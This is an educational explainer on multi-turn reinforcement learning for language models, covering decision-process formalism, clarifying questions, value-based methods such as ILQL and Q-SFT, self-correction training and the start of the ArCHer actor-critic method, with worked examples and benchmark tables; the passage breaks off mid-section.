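# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models: value-based, policy-based and model-based methods, and their link to self-correction training

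## Dialogue and revision as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and reward. The system acts, its environment responds, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the language model is trained to write replies that the second model scores highly. RLHF rewards one reply at a time, while multi-turn reinforcement learning rewards a whole conversation, a whole task with software tools, or a series of attempts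 at one problem. A turn here means one complete message or action by the model, followed by whatever the user, tool or environment sends back.

### Why good replies can add up to a bad conversation

People often leave details out of their requests. Someone might ask for a function and mention only after seeing a draft that the list can be empty. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects models by splitting roughly 100 complete instructions for each of six tasks into pieces and having another language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, the average score fell by 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. (The paper's introduction gives the averages as 90% and 65%, a relative fall of 28%, so the two figures were presumably averaged differently.) The scoring favoured the conversations,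 since a model could attempt an answer at every turn and only its best attempt counted.

The models lost more consistency than skill. Their best-case scores, meaning the 90th percentile over ten runs of the same instruction, dropped by 15%, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112%. Laban and colleagues found that the models guessed at missing details, offered a final solution too early, and then relied on their own wrong drafts.

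Those models date from 2025 or earlier. On the newer benchmark *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 still falls from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grading model was not given tool results from earlier requests and so could not always identify the source of reused information.

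Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that rewarding each reply by itself makes models passive, and that high rewards at every turn don't guarantee a high reward at the end of the conversation. For example, when a user wants an engaging article, a model can write a decent introduction and a decent list of conclusions that may still not form a coherent whole. Asking about the tone would have received a lower immediate reward but helped the user more.

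Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, also link premature answers to next-turn rewards. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, first to hold back from answering while information was missing, and then to match, token by token, the probabilities that the same model assigned when it saw all the information in one message. On mathematics problems, the trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-turn scores. This suggests that most of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance comes from learned behaviour rather than missing ability. Because the training did not use reinforcement learning, the result also shows that multi-turn rewards are not the only way to close the gap.

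*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a different explanation for the results of Laban and colleagues. The simulated users in their experiment leave wrong assumptions uncorrected, and a model tuned to the average user misreads what these particular users mean. A separate module that rewrites the user's messages recovers much of the lost performance. Both explanations can be true, because a model that asked more questions would misread users less often.

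### The decision process

To reward a conversation as a whole, researchers describe it as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \rho, \gamma)$. In a dialogue the parts are as follows:

- The state $s$ is the history, i.e. everything the user, the model and any tools have written so far.
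- The action $a$ is the model's next reply.
- The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The next state is the old history plus the reply plus the response to it, so all the uncertainty lies in what the user or tool sends back.
- The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number. In many tasks it stays at zero until the end and then records success or failure (an outcome reward).
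- The distribution $\rho$ covers the possible opening prompts, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later.

The language model itself is the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$: a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply in each state. A full record of one interaction is a trajectory, $\tau$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards over its trajectories,

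$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\bigl[\,r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\, r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\,\bigr],$$

where $T$ is the number of actions in the interaction.

A process is "Markov" if the next state depends only on the present state and action. Treating a single message as the state breaks this property, because what a user says next depends on the whole exchange. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) point out in *LMRL Gym* that using all the previous tokens as the state restores it. However, the state then keeps growing, and the model hardly ever meets the same one twice.

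Ordinary preference training is the special case $T = 1$. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call it a degenerate decision process, in which the episode ends after one prompt, one reply and one reward. Its objective reduces to $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)]$, which does not depend on what the user would say next.

The history is also incomplete. For example, a person planning a trip has a budget and a preference for beaches or museums, but may have mentioned neither. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) separates the true state of the world from what the model observes. Hong, Levine and Dragan use a narrower version, the hidden-parameter MDP, in which an unseen variable $z$ describes the user and affects both how that user responds and which replies earn reward. The model need not represent $z$ explicitly, since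 it can infer it from the history. Including $z$ in the formalism explains why asking a question can be useful, because the answer carries information about $z$. They write that a model trained on single replies gives its best guess in one step and doesn't try to find out more.

An action can be defined as either a single token or a whole reply. Hong, Levine and Dragan treat every token as an action. The state grows by one token at a time, with no outside randomness, until the model emits its end-of-message marker and the other party's response is added to the history.

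Ten replies of 200 tokens make 2,000 decisions at the token level and ten at the turn level. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, a reward at the end of the conversation keeps about 90% of its value at the first reply if each turn is a decision, but only about two billionths if each token is. Developers can set the token discount to 1, but training still has to pass the signal back through 2,000 steps. Treating each reply as a single action shortens the sequence but leaves too many possible actions to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible replies of 200 tokens, and no algorithm can look through them all for the best one. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) nests one decision process inside another, with turns as the actions at the upper level and tokens at the lower.

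### Asking or guessing

Four quantities recur in nearly all of this work. The return is the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of the interaction, with discounting if there is any. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy carries on from there. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

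$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

or how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

Suppose a user asks a question about "football" and is equally likely to mean the American game or soccer. The model receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it answers at once, it has to guess the game and succeeds 50% of the time. If it first asks which game the user means, it receives a reward of −0.1 for the delay, and the answer that follows succeeds 90% of the time. Without discounting, $Q(\text{answer}) = 0.5$ and $Q(\text{ask}) = -0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8$. A policy that asks half the time has $V = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

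| Action | Immediate cost | Chance of success | Q | Advantage | Score if judging stops after the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| Ask first | 0.1 | 90% | 0.8 | +0.15 | 0 |

Both Q and the advantage depend on the policy. If the policy asked 90% of the time, $V$ would rise to 0.77 and the advantage of asking would shrink to 0.03, because $V$ would mostly reflect the value of asking. The value of asking also depends on how the model later uses the answer. If the model asked but ignored the answer, success would stay at 50% and $Q(\text{ask})$ would fall to 0.4, below the value of guessing.

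The last column shows where ordinary preference data can go wrong. A rater who sees only the first reply compares an answer that has an even chance of being right with a question that has not yet answered anything, and so prefers the answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that models rarely ask clarifying questions because the standard procedure can lead raters to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. Their experiments do not inspect the training data of commercial models.

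They did test the remedy. Simulated users, each with a particular meaning in mind, responded to the model's question and received a final answer, and the preference label depended on whether that answer was right. In the football case, the labels would compare 0.9 for asking with 0.5 for answering directly, so asking would be preferred. Ties went to the direct answer, which works like a very small penalty for asking. Across three base models, the new labels raised F1, a score for how well the answers cover what the different users wanted, by 4–5% over standard labels. Models trained this way also got better at deciding when a question was unnecessary, though by only 3%.

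### Estimating values and changing the policy

Nobody hands the trainer a table of Q-values. The usual starting point for estimating them is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of the state it leads to:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[V^\pi(s')\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For the question about football, the immediate reward is −0.1 and the state after the user's response has value 0.9, which gives 0.8 again.

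A Monte Carlo estimate plays conversations through to the end and averages the returns. Asking yields 0.9 in nine conversations out of ten and −0.1 in the tenth, so the average settles at 0.8 over many conversations, but the return from any single one is a noisy estimate. Wu and colleagues use an estimate of this kind as the reward in *CollabLLM*. A language model plays the user for a few turns after each candidate reply, and the reply's score depends on how the simulated conversation turns out. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 16.5% accuracy on hard mathematics problems in dialogue, against 12.5% for the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. In a study with 201 human participants, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

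Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its estimate after one step, before the episode ends. Its target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where a trained network called a critic supplies $V(s')$. Training reduces the TD error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the difference between this target and the current estimate. If the critic correctly values the next state at 0.9, every observation of the question gives a target of 0.8, with no noise. If the critic wrongly values the next state at 0.5, the target becomes 0.4, and asking is valued below guessing until the critic improves. TD learning therefore reduces noise but depends on a critic that may be wrong.

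Policy gradient methods change the language model's parameters $\theta$ directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \bigl(R_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the return from turn $t$ onwards and $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, often an estimate of $V$. As Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, explain, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can reduce its variance a great deal. Without one, every lucky guess about football has a return of 1 and pushes the model towards guessing. With a baseline of 0.65 a lucky guess counts +0.35 and an unlucky one −0.65, and over many conversations guessing loses ground. Put the first-reply scores from the table in place of the returns, and the same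 formula trains the model to stop asking.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the dominant algorithm in RLHF, calculates the ratio of the new policy's probability for each action to the old policy's, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. Developers can then take several update steps on one batch of data without the policy drifting too far from the one that produced the data.

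Most such training also subtracts a KL penalty, $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, from the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty helps to preserve fluent language and makes it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the reward, but it also preserves the reference model's habits, including those that earn less reward. If the reference model asks about football only 10% of the time, the best compromise between reward and penalty is to ask 69% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 13% of the time when $\beta = 1$.

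The simplest alternative is behaviour cloning, supervised training that raises the probability of the replies in recorded interactions. Zhang, Geng and colleagues note that pre-training on web text is itself behaviour cloning. Filtered behaviour cloning trains only on the successful interactions. Suppose that half the football conversations in a log began with a question and half with a guess, and that of every 100 conversations, 45 began with a question and succeeded, while 25 began with a guess and succeeded. A model that imitates the successes will ask a question first 64% of the time, up from 50% in the log, but about a third of the conversations it imitates succeeded through a lucky guess. Abdulhai and colleagues built several of their benchmark tasks to test whether an algorithm can distinguish a lucky win from a good strategy and learn from a good move in a lost game. Working out which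 turns or tokens deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

### Three families of methods

Liu and colleagues describe the old division of reinforcement learning into value-based and policy-based methods. Value-based methods estimate $V$ or $Q$ and derive the policy from them, for instance by shifting the language model's token probabilities towards tokens with high $Q$. Policy-based methods, such as REINFORCE, adjust the model directly from sampled interactions. Researchers working on multi-turn language models often add a third family, model-based methods, which learn an environment model or use an existing one to predict what the user, tool or environment will return.

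One source of this three-way division is a sentence in the related-work section of *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024). They list four papers under value-based methods: Farebrother and colleagues on training value functions through classification, Shani and colleagues on preferences in multi-turn settings, Snell and colleagues on implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), and the *ArCHer* paper by Zhou and colleagues. They list two under policy-based methods: Shao and colleagues, whose DeepSeekMath paper introduced the critic-free algorithm GRPO, and Xiong and colleagues on preference learning for mathematics agents. They list only "Hong et al., 2024" under model-based methods.

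That entry appears to be a mistake. The only Hong in the preprint's reference list is the first author of *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), a paper on preference tuning. *ORPO* adds a term to ordinary supervised training that raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. It works on fixed pairs of replies and uses neither an environment model nor multi-turn reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues very probably meant the paper by Hong, Levine and Dragan, in which a language model generates whole dialogues for an agent to learn from. *ArCHer*, which Kumar co-wrote, cites a 2023 paper by Hong and colleagues for the example of asking about preferences before planning a trip.

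Even the corrected citation only partly fits its label, because once the dialogues exist, Hong, Levine and Dragan train their agent on them with offline value-based reinforcement learning, which learns only from a fixed set of records. *ArCHer* is nominally value-based, but it trains a critic for turns and then uses the critic's estimates in a policy gradient over tokens. PPO usually includes a critic too, and one variant of *CollabLLM* combines PPO with a simulated user. The three families are components that a single system can combine, and a system's label reflects which component its developers worked on most.

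### A second attempt as a turn

Kumar and colleagues place their own work outside the three families. They use an existing reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE with a KL penalty, rather than proposing a new one, and apply it to a problem that at first does not look like a conversation. A model solves a mathematics problem, reads an instruction saying that there might be an error, and writes a new solution without a user supplying any missing detail.

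The formalism also fits revision. In the second turn the state is $[x, \hat{y}_1, p_1]$, where $x$ is the problem, $\hat{y}_1$ the first attempt and $p_1$ the instruction to revise. The action is the new attempt, $\hat{y}_2$. The transition is trivial, because the same instruction follows whether the first attempt was right or wrong. During training, an answer checker supplies the reward, and the basic objective is the sum of the rewards for both attempts. At test time there is no checker, so the model has to judge for itself whether it made a mistake. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

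The two cases differ in whether the extra turn adds information. In the football example, success rises from 50% to 90% because the user's response supplies something the model could not have inferred. A revision turn adds nothing new, since whether the first attempt is correct already follows from the problem and the attempt, both of which are in the state, though the model cannot always work it out. Any gain has to come from rereading its own text and reasoning better, and without special training there may be no gain. Before Kumar and colleagues trained it with their method, SCoRe, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second, so revising had a lower Q than leaving the answer alone.

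## Learning token values from recorded dialogues: ILQL

If a developer knew the Q-value of every possible next token, they could improve a language model by making the better tokens more likely. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov et al., 2022) showed how to estimate those values from a fixed set of recorded dialogues. The method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), needs no live users or simulator during training, and it learns from both successful and unsuccessful conversations. It is the basic example of value-based methods, and several later methods reuse its loss functions or try to fix their weaknesses.

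### Estimating a maximum from recorded choices

Ordinary Q-learning aims at the values of the best possible policy, so its version of the Bellman equation assumes that the best available action comes next:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr].$$

For a language model, the maximum is over some 50,000 tokens, but the recorded dialogues contain only a few of them after any given history. The network's values for the others are guesses, and some are too high. The maximum selects those, and the next update passes the error back to the preceding token. An offline system can't correct these values by trying the overrated tokens and getting less reward than predicted, as a system that talked to users could.

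ILQL avoids the problem with a technique that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine had introduced a year earlier under the name implicit Q-learning (IQL). Training fits Q and V together and uses only tokens that occur in the data. The loss for Q is the squared difference from a one-step target:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Bigl[\bigl(r + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $a$ the token that followed it and $h'$ the next history. There is no maximum in this formula. It enters indirectly through V, which has a lopsided loss:

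$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\bigr|\,u^2\Bigr], \qquad u = Q(h,a) - V(h).$$

The number $\tau$ (unrelated to the trajectory $\tau$) lies between 0.5 and 1. The loss weights an error by $\tau$ if the recorded token is worth more than V, and by $1-\tau$ if it is worth less. The value that minimises this loss is called an expectile.

Suppose that half the dialogues continue from some history with a token worth 1 and half with a token worth 0. The loss is then proportional to $\tau(1-V)^2 + (1-\tau)V^2$, which is smallest at $V = \tau$. The estimate is therefore 0.5, the ordinary average, when $\tau = 0.5$, and rises to 0.9, close to the value of the better token, when $\tau = 0.9$. In general, the expectile moves from the mean of the recorded actions towards their maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).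 The estimate still depends on how often the better token was recorded. If only one dialogue in ten continued with it, $V$ at $\tau = 0.9$ would be 0.5.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) gives the reason for keeping V instead of applying the lopsided loss directly to Q: in a random environment, the target depends on the environment's response as well as on the choice of action. In the football example, a 0.9 expectile taken directly over the outcomes would value guessing at 0.90 and asking at 0.89, because it gives little weight to unlucky outcomes. The squared loss for Q averages over the user's responses and gives the correct values, 0.5 and 0.8. ILQL applies the expectile only to V, where the spread comes from choices the model can make.

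### Steering an imitation model

ILQL does not train a new policy. Snell and colleagues first trained an ordinary imitation model on the dialogues, here written $\pi_{\text{data}}$, and then used the values to adjust its probabilities as it writes:

$$\log \pi(a \mid h) = \log \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid h) + \beta\bigl(Q(h,a) - V(h)\bigr) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with $\tau = 0.9$, the good token has an advantage of $1 - 0.9 = +0.1$ and the bad one has an advantage of $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$. If the imitation model gives each a probability of 50% and $\beta = 2$, the rule multiplies the two probabilities by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.17$. After rescaling, the good token has a probability of about 88% and the bad one about 12%.

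V is the same for every token at that point, so it cancels in the rescaling. With $\tau = 0.5$, the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5, and the split would still be 88 to 12. The choice of $\tau$ matters one token earlier, where V is the target for Q.

The imitation term keeps the output close to language that people wrote, and $\beta$ sets how far the values can move it from that language. This $\beta$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ in a KL penalty, so a larger number here means a weaker tie to the reference model. Developers can change $\beta$ after training. On a task of writing Reddit comments, human raters judged the output at $\beta = 4$ more diverse than the output at $\beta = 32$ in 282 of 289 comparisons.

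The training losses avoid evaluating Q on unrecorded tokens, but the sampling rule also requires a Q-value for these tokens, because it covers the whole vocabulary at every step. Imitation models give a little probability even to absurd continuations. If such a token has a probability of 0.1% and the network overestimates its Q by 1 relative to all the others, its probability rises to about 75% at $\beta = 8$, one of the settings that Snell and colleagues used.

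They therefore added a conservatism term, borrowed from an earlier method called conservative Q-learning (CQL):

$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\log \frac{e^{Q(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h,a')}}\right].$$

This is the usual loss for next-token prediction, applied to Q-values. It raises the value of the recorded token relative to the others, so an unrecorded token can't keep a high value by accident. It also introduces some bias against good but rare tokens. The weight $\alpha$ ranged from 1.0 on dialogue to 0.0001 on the word game Wordle, and Snell and colleagues report that performance did not depend on it much. Cutting off the imitation model's least likely tokens often worked too, but needed more tuning.

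### Why repeated updates can beat imitation

A simpler approach estimates how well the recorded dialogues went, on average, after each token, and then favours the tokens with the best averages. This is one-step improvement, because the estimates are for a speaker who goes on behaving as in the data. Snell and colleagues implement it in their experiments as ILQL with $\tau = 0.5$. With a higher $\tau$, each value is calculated as if the next choice will be better than average, and repeated updates carry this effect back to the start of the reply.

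The ILQL paper gives the example of a system that has to write praise for a film. Sentences that begin "The movie was" tend to be positive and those that begin "The movie wasn't" tend to be negative, but the most positive sentences begin with "The movie wasn't". Suppose that every continuation of "was" earns a reward of 0.6, while one in five continuations of "wasn't" earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The average reward after "wasn't" is 0.2, so a one-step method chooses "was". With $\tau = 0.9$, the value of "wasn't" rises to 0.69 and ILQL chooses it, on the assumption that it can pick the right continuation afterwards. With $\tau = 0.8$, the value is only 0.5 and ILQL chooses "was", as the one-step method does. The advantage of repeated updates therefore depends on $\tau$, which developers have to tune.

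Filtered imitation can copy the best sentences in this example because they occur whole in the data. It works less well when no single dialogue is good throughout. Value learning can in principle combine the strong opening of a dialogue that later failed with the strong ending of another, which researchers call stitching. For language models, two dialogues with different openings never share a state, so stitching depends on the network's ability to generalise between similar situations.

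Snell and colleagues built a set of Wordle games with the same trap. A Wordle player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each one which letters are right. In their set, 9% of the games came from a strong strategy. Another 45.5% opened with the strong strategy's first two guesses and then repeated them, and the remaining 45.5% came from a mediocre strategy. Only about one in six games with the strong opening went on to follow the strong strategy. One-step values favoured the mediocre opening, while ILQL more often gave the strong opening the higher value.

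The researchers designed that dataset to separate the two methods, so their test on human games is better evidence of how much the difference matters in practice. The test used 214,930 games that players had shared on Twitter. The tweets showed only the colour patterns, so the researchers filled in words that fitted. With a reward of −1 per wrong guess, ILQL scored −2.13, one-step values −2.23, filtered imitation −2.38 and plain imitation −2.61. The methods ranked as predicted, but ILQL's repeated updates saved only a tenth of a guess per game compared with one-step values.

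### Results on dialogue

The main dialogue test used Visual Dialogue, a dataset in which one speaker asks questions about a picture that only the other can see. The model played the questioner against a simulated partner and received a reward of −1 for every turn until the conversation identified the picture well enough. A second version of the reward subtracted 2 whenever the partner answered just "yes" or "no". A third extended this penalty to other uninformative answers, such as "I can't tell". The penalties depend on the partner's answers, so the model has to learn which questions lead to uninformative ones.

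| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Broader penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered imitation | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Plain imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

The methods score nearly the same on the standard reward, with a margin of error of about 0.13 on each score. The people in the dataset were already good at this task, which left little to improve. Imitation did badly once the reward penalized yes/no questions, because the recorded dialogues are full of them. The ILQL model trained with this penalty still scored −5.41 on the standard reward, so asking different questions barely hurt its performance on the original task.

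Under the yes/no penalty, most of the gain comes from having a value function. One-step values account for 4.94 of the 5.28 points between plain imitation and ILQL, and repeated updates add the other 0.34. Even this small difference slightly favors ILQL, because Snell and colleagues report the best of twelve combinations of $\tau$ and $\beta$ for ILQL but the best of only three settings for the one-step method. Repeated updates help more clearly under the broader penalty, where they add 1.06 points.

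The ILQL paper also compared token values with a version of ILQL that values whole questions. This version samples between 4 and 16 candidate questions and asks the one with the highest Q. It scored −5.89 under the yes/no penalty and took 22.1 seconds per dialogue, against −5.57 and 5.1 seconds for the token version. It also lacked the conservatism term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token values. CHAI, an earlier method that does use conservatism with whole replies, matched ILQL's −5.57 but took 12.1 seconds and was more sensitive to its settings. Token values were therefore faster to use, with no clear advantage in quality. Questions in this dataset are also short, so they barely test the difficulty of carrying rewards back over long replies, for which *ArCHer* later criticised token-level values.

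ILQL took about twice as long to train as ordinary supervised methods. Training involves three networks: the imitation model, the value model and a slowly updated copy of the value model that supplies stable targets. Generating text requires two of them. All three were copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, and no training run took more than three days on one graphics processor. At that scale, the scores are useful for comparing algorithms but don't predict how much a current model would gain. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) later applied ILQL's loss functions to open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters when training on synthetic interactions.

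A broader test by Abdulhai and colleagues was less favourable to repeated updates. They compared ILQL with Monte Carlo values, which a network learns directly from the returns in the data. In the scores below, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 the average in the data and 100 the maximum.

| Task | Filtered imitation | Monte Carlo values | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
| Text navigation | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
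| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Car Dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

ILQL outperformed the other methods where the text is simple and stitching helps, but was outperformed in all three conversational tasks. When playing a car dealer, it scored below the average of its training data. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that full temporal-difference learning is harder to scale to complex text. This is plausible because errors in the network's estimates can build up from token to token over a long reply.

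### Making value learning scale

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the trouble to the squared-error loss. The targets in value learning are noisy, and they keep changing because they come from a network that is still learning. The paper instead divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each bin, with the same cross-entropy loss that language models use for tokens. A target of 0.73 becomes a small bell curve over about six neighbouring bins, and the mean of the predicted distribution is the value estimate.

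On the Wordle data from the ILQL paper, this change improved the performance of a 125-million-parameter model by 40%, measured by how often it guessed the word on the next turn of a partly played game. The underlying algorithm was Q-learning with a CQL-style penalty, so the figure does not show how much ILQL itself would gain. Farebrother and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards in Atari games and found that the new loss was more robust than squared error. Predicting bins while keeping the squared error brought no benefit, which suggests that the improvement came from the loss.

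ILQL also attaches new, randomly initialised output layers for Q and V to a pre-trained model. The network keeps its internal representation of language but has to learn from nothing how to turn it into values. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, removed these layers and trained the ordinary token probabilities to act as values. Their loss is a weighted form of supervised training:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Bigl[w \log p(a \mid s) + \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{a' \neq a} \log p(a' \mid s)\Bigr], \qquad w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a' \mid s')}.$$

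Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the vocabulary size, and the rewards are scaled so that the return never exceeds 1. The weight $w$ is the estimated value of the recorded token, and the remaining $1-w$ is split equally among the other tokens. If a token follows a given history half the time and its value is 0.8, the model learns a probability of about 0.4. Dividing by the imitation model's 0.5 recovers the 0.8, which is why $w$ includes that division. The learned probability lies between $\pi_{\text{data}} Q^*$ and $Q^*$ for all but negligible values, so the method is conservative without a separate term. To generate text, the system multiplies the imitation model's probabilities by $e^{\beta p}$.

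On Twenty Questions, with the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 medium, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and plain imitation −17.3. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Q-SFT succeeded in 22% of attempts (averaging the six task types equally), against 9.5% for ILQL and 14% for imitation. ILQL was slightly ahead on Wordle, scoring −2.08 to Q-SFT's −2.11. Both methods started from random weights there, so Q-SFT had no pre-training to preserve. Hong and colleagues also trained larger versions of GPT-2 on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, and Q-SFT's lead over ILQL was large for the bigger models. This supports their explanation, although the biggest model had only about 1.5 billion parameters.

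*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses ILQL's losses to learn one value for each complete action of an agent, rather than for each token. Its system, STEP-HRL, also replaces the growing history with a short state made up of the current subtask, the latest observation and a summary of progress that the model rewrites after every step. One language model sets the subtasks, chooses the actions and writes the summaries, with a separate critic for each role.

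Advantage-weighted regression then uses the values to train the policy. It imitates each recorded action with a weight that grows exponentially with the action's advantage. Snell and colleagues had tried this with token values and found it less reliable than steering the imitation model. Its best score on the yes/no task was −5.96, and its results varied about six times as much between settings as those from steering. Zhen and colleagues used it successfully with one weight per action, and their agent needs no value network after training.

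With the open model Llama-3-8B, STEP-HRL succeeded in 97.8% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75.4% for GLIDER, an earlier offline method that also divides tasks into subtasks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, STEP-HRL scored 77.8 and GLIDER scored 68.3. Value learning accounts for only part of this gain, because STEP-HRL already beat the earlier methods after behaviour cloning on the same short states. Offline value learning then improved it further.

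Token values have meanwhile had some success in mathematics. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, argue that a critic has too little information when it must infer both the right answer and how the policy is likely to continue from one unfinished solution. They also give it up to 32 other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. Their critic reuses the language model's existing output layer, as Q-SFT does, and learns by classification, like the method of Farebrother and colleagues. Its error fell from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third of a solution, where values are hardest to predict.

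They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with PPO, using the change in the critic's estimate at each token as that token's advantage. The model reached 29.3% accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 11.5% with an ordinary critic trained on the same records and 19.0% with GRPO, which uses no critic. Each problem needed only a single reply, and the researchers could have the model attempt it as often as they liked. A log of human conversations usually contains only one continuation of each conversation, so a critic for dialogue would need a simulated user to produce other continuations.

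## A critic for turns and a policy for tokens: ArCHer

Propagating a reward back through every token of a conversation is slow. Zhou and colleagues report that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, while filtered imitation took less than a day. Assigning values to whole replies avoids this delay, but there are too many possible replies to search for the best one. CHAI, the whole-reply method that matched ILQL on Visual Dialogue, samples a few candidates from an imitation model and sends the one with the highest Q-value. The imitation model never improves, so CHAI can only choose among replies that the model already tends to write.

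ArCHer (Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure) trains a critic to estimate the values of whole replies, then uses those values in a policy gradient to train the language model token by token. Only the critic needs data from real interactions, which is slow and expensive to collect.

### The two-level algorithm

Training repeats three steps. First, the system runs the current policy in a batch of conversations, 128 in most experiments. It stores each turn in a replay buffer as a record $(s, a, r, s')$ containing the history, the reply, the reward and the next history. The buffer also holds turns from earlier versions of the policy, so the critic learns off-policy.

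Second, the critic takes 50 update steps on records from the buffer. It has two losses:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad L_V = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\Bigl[\bigl(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

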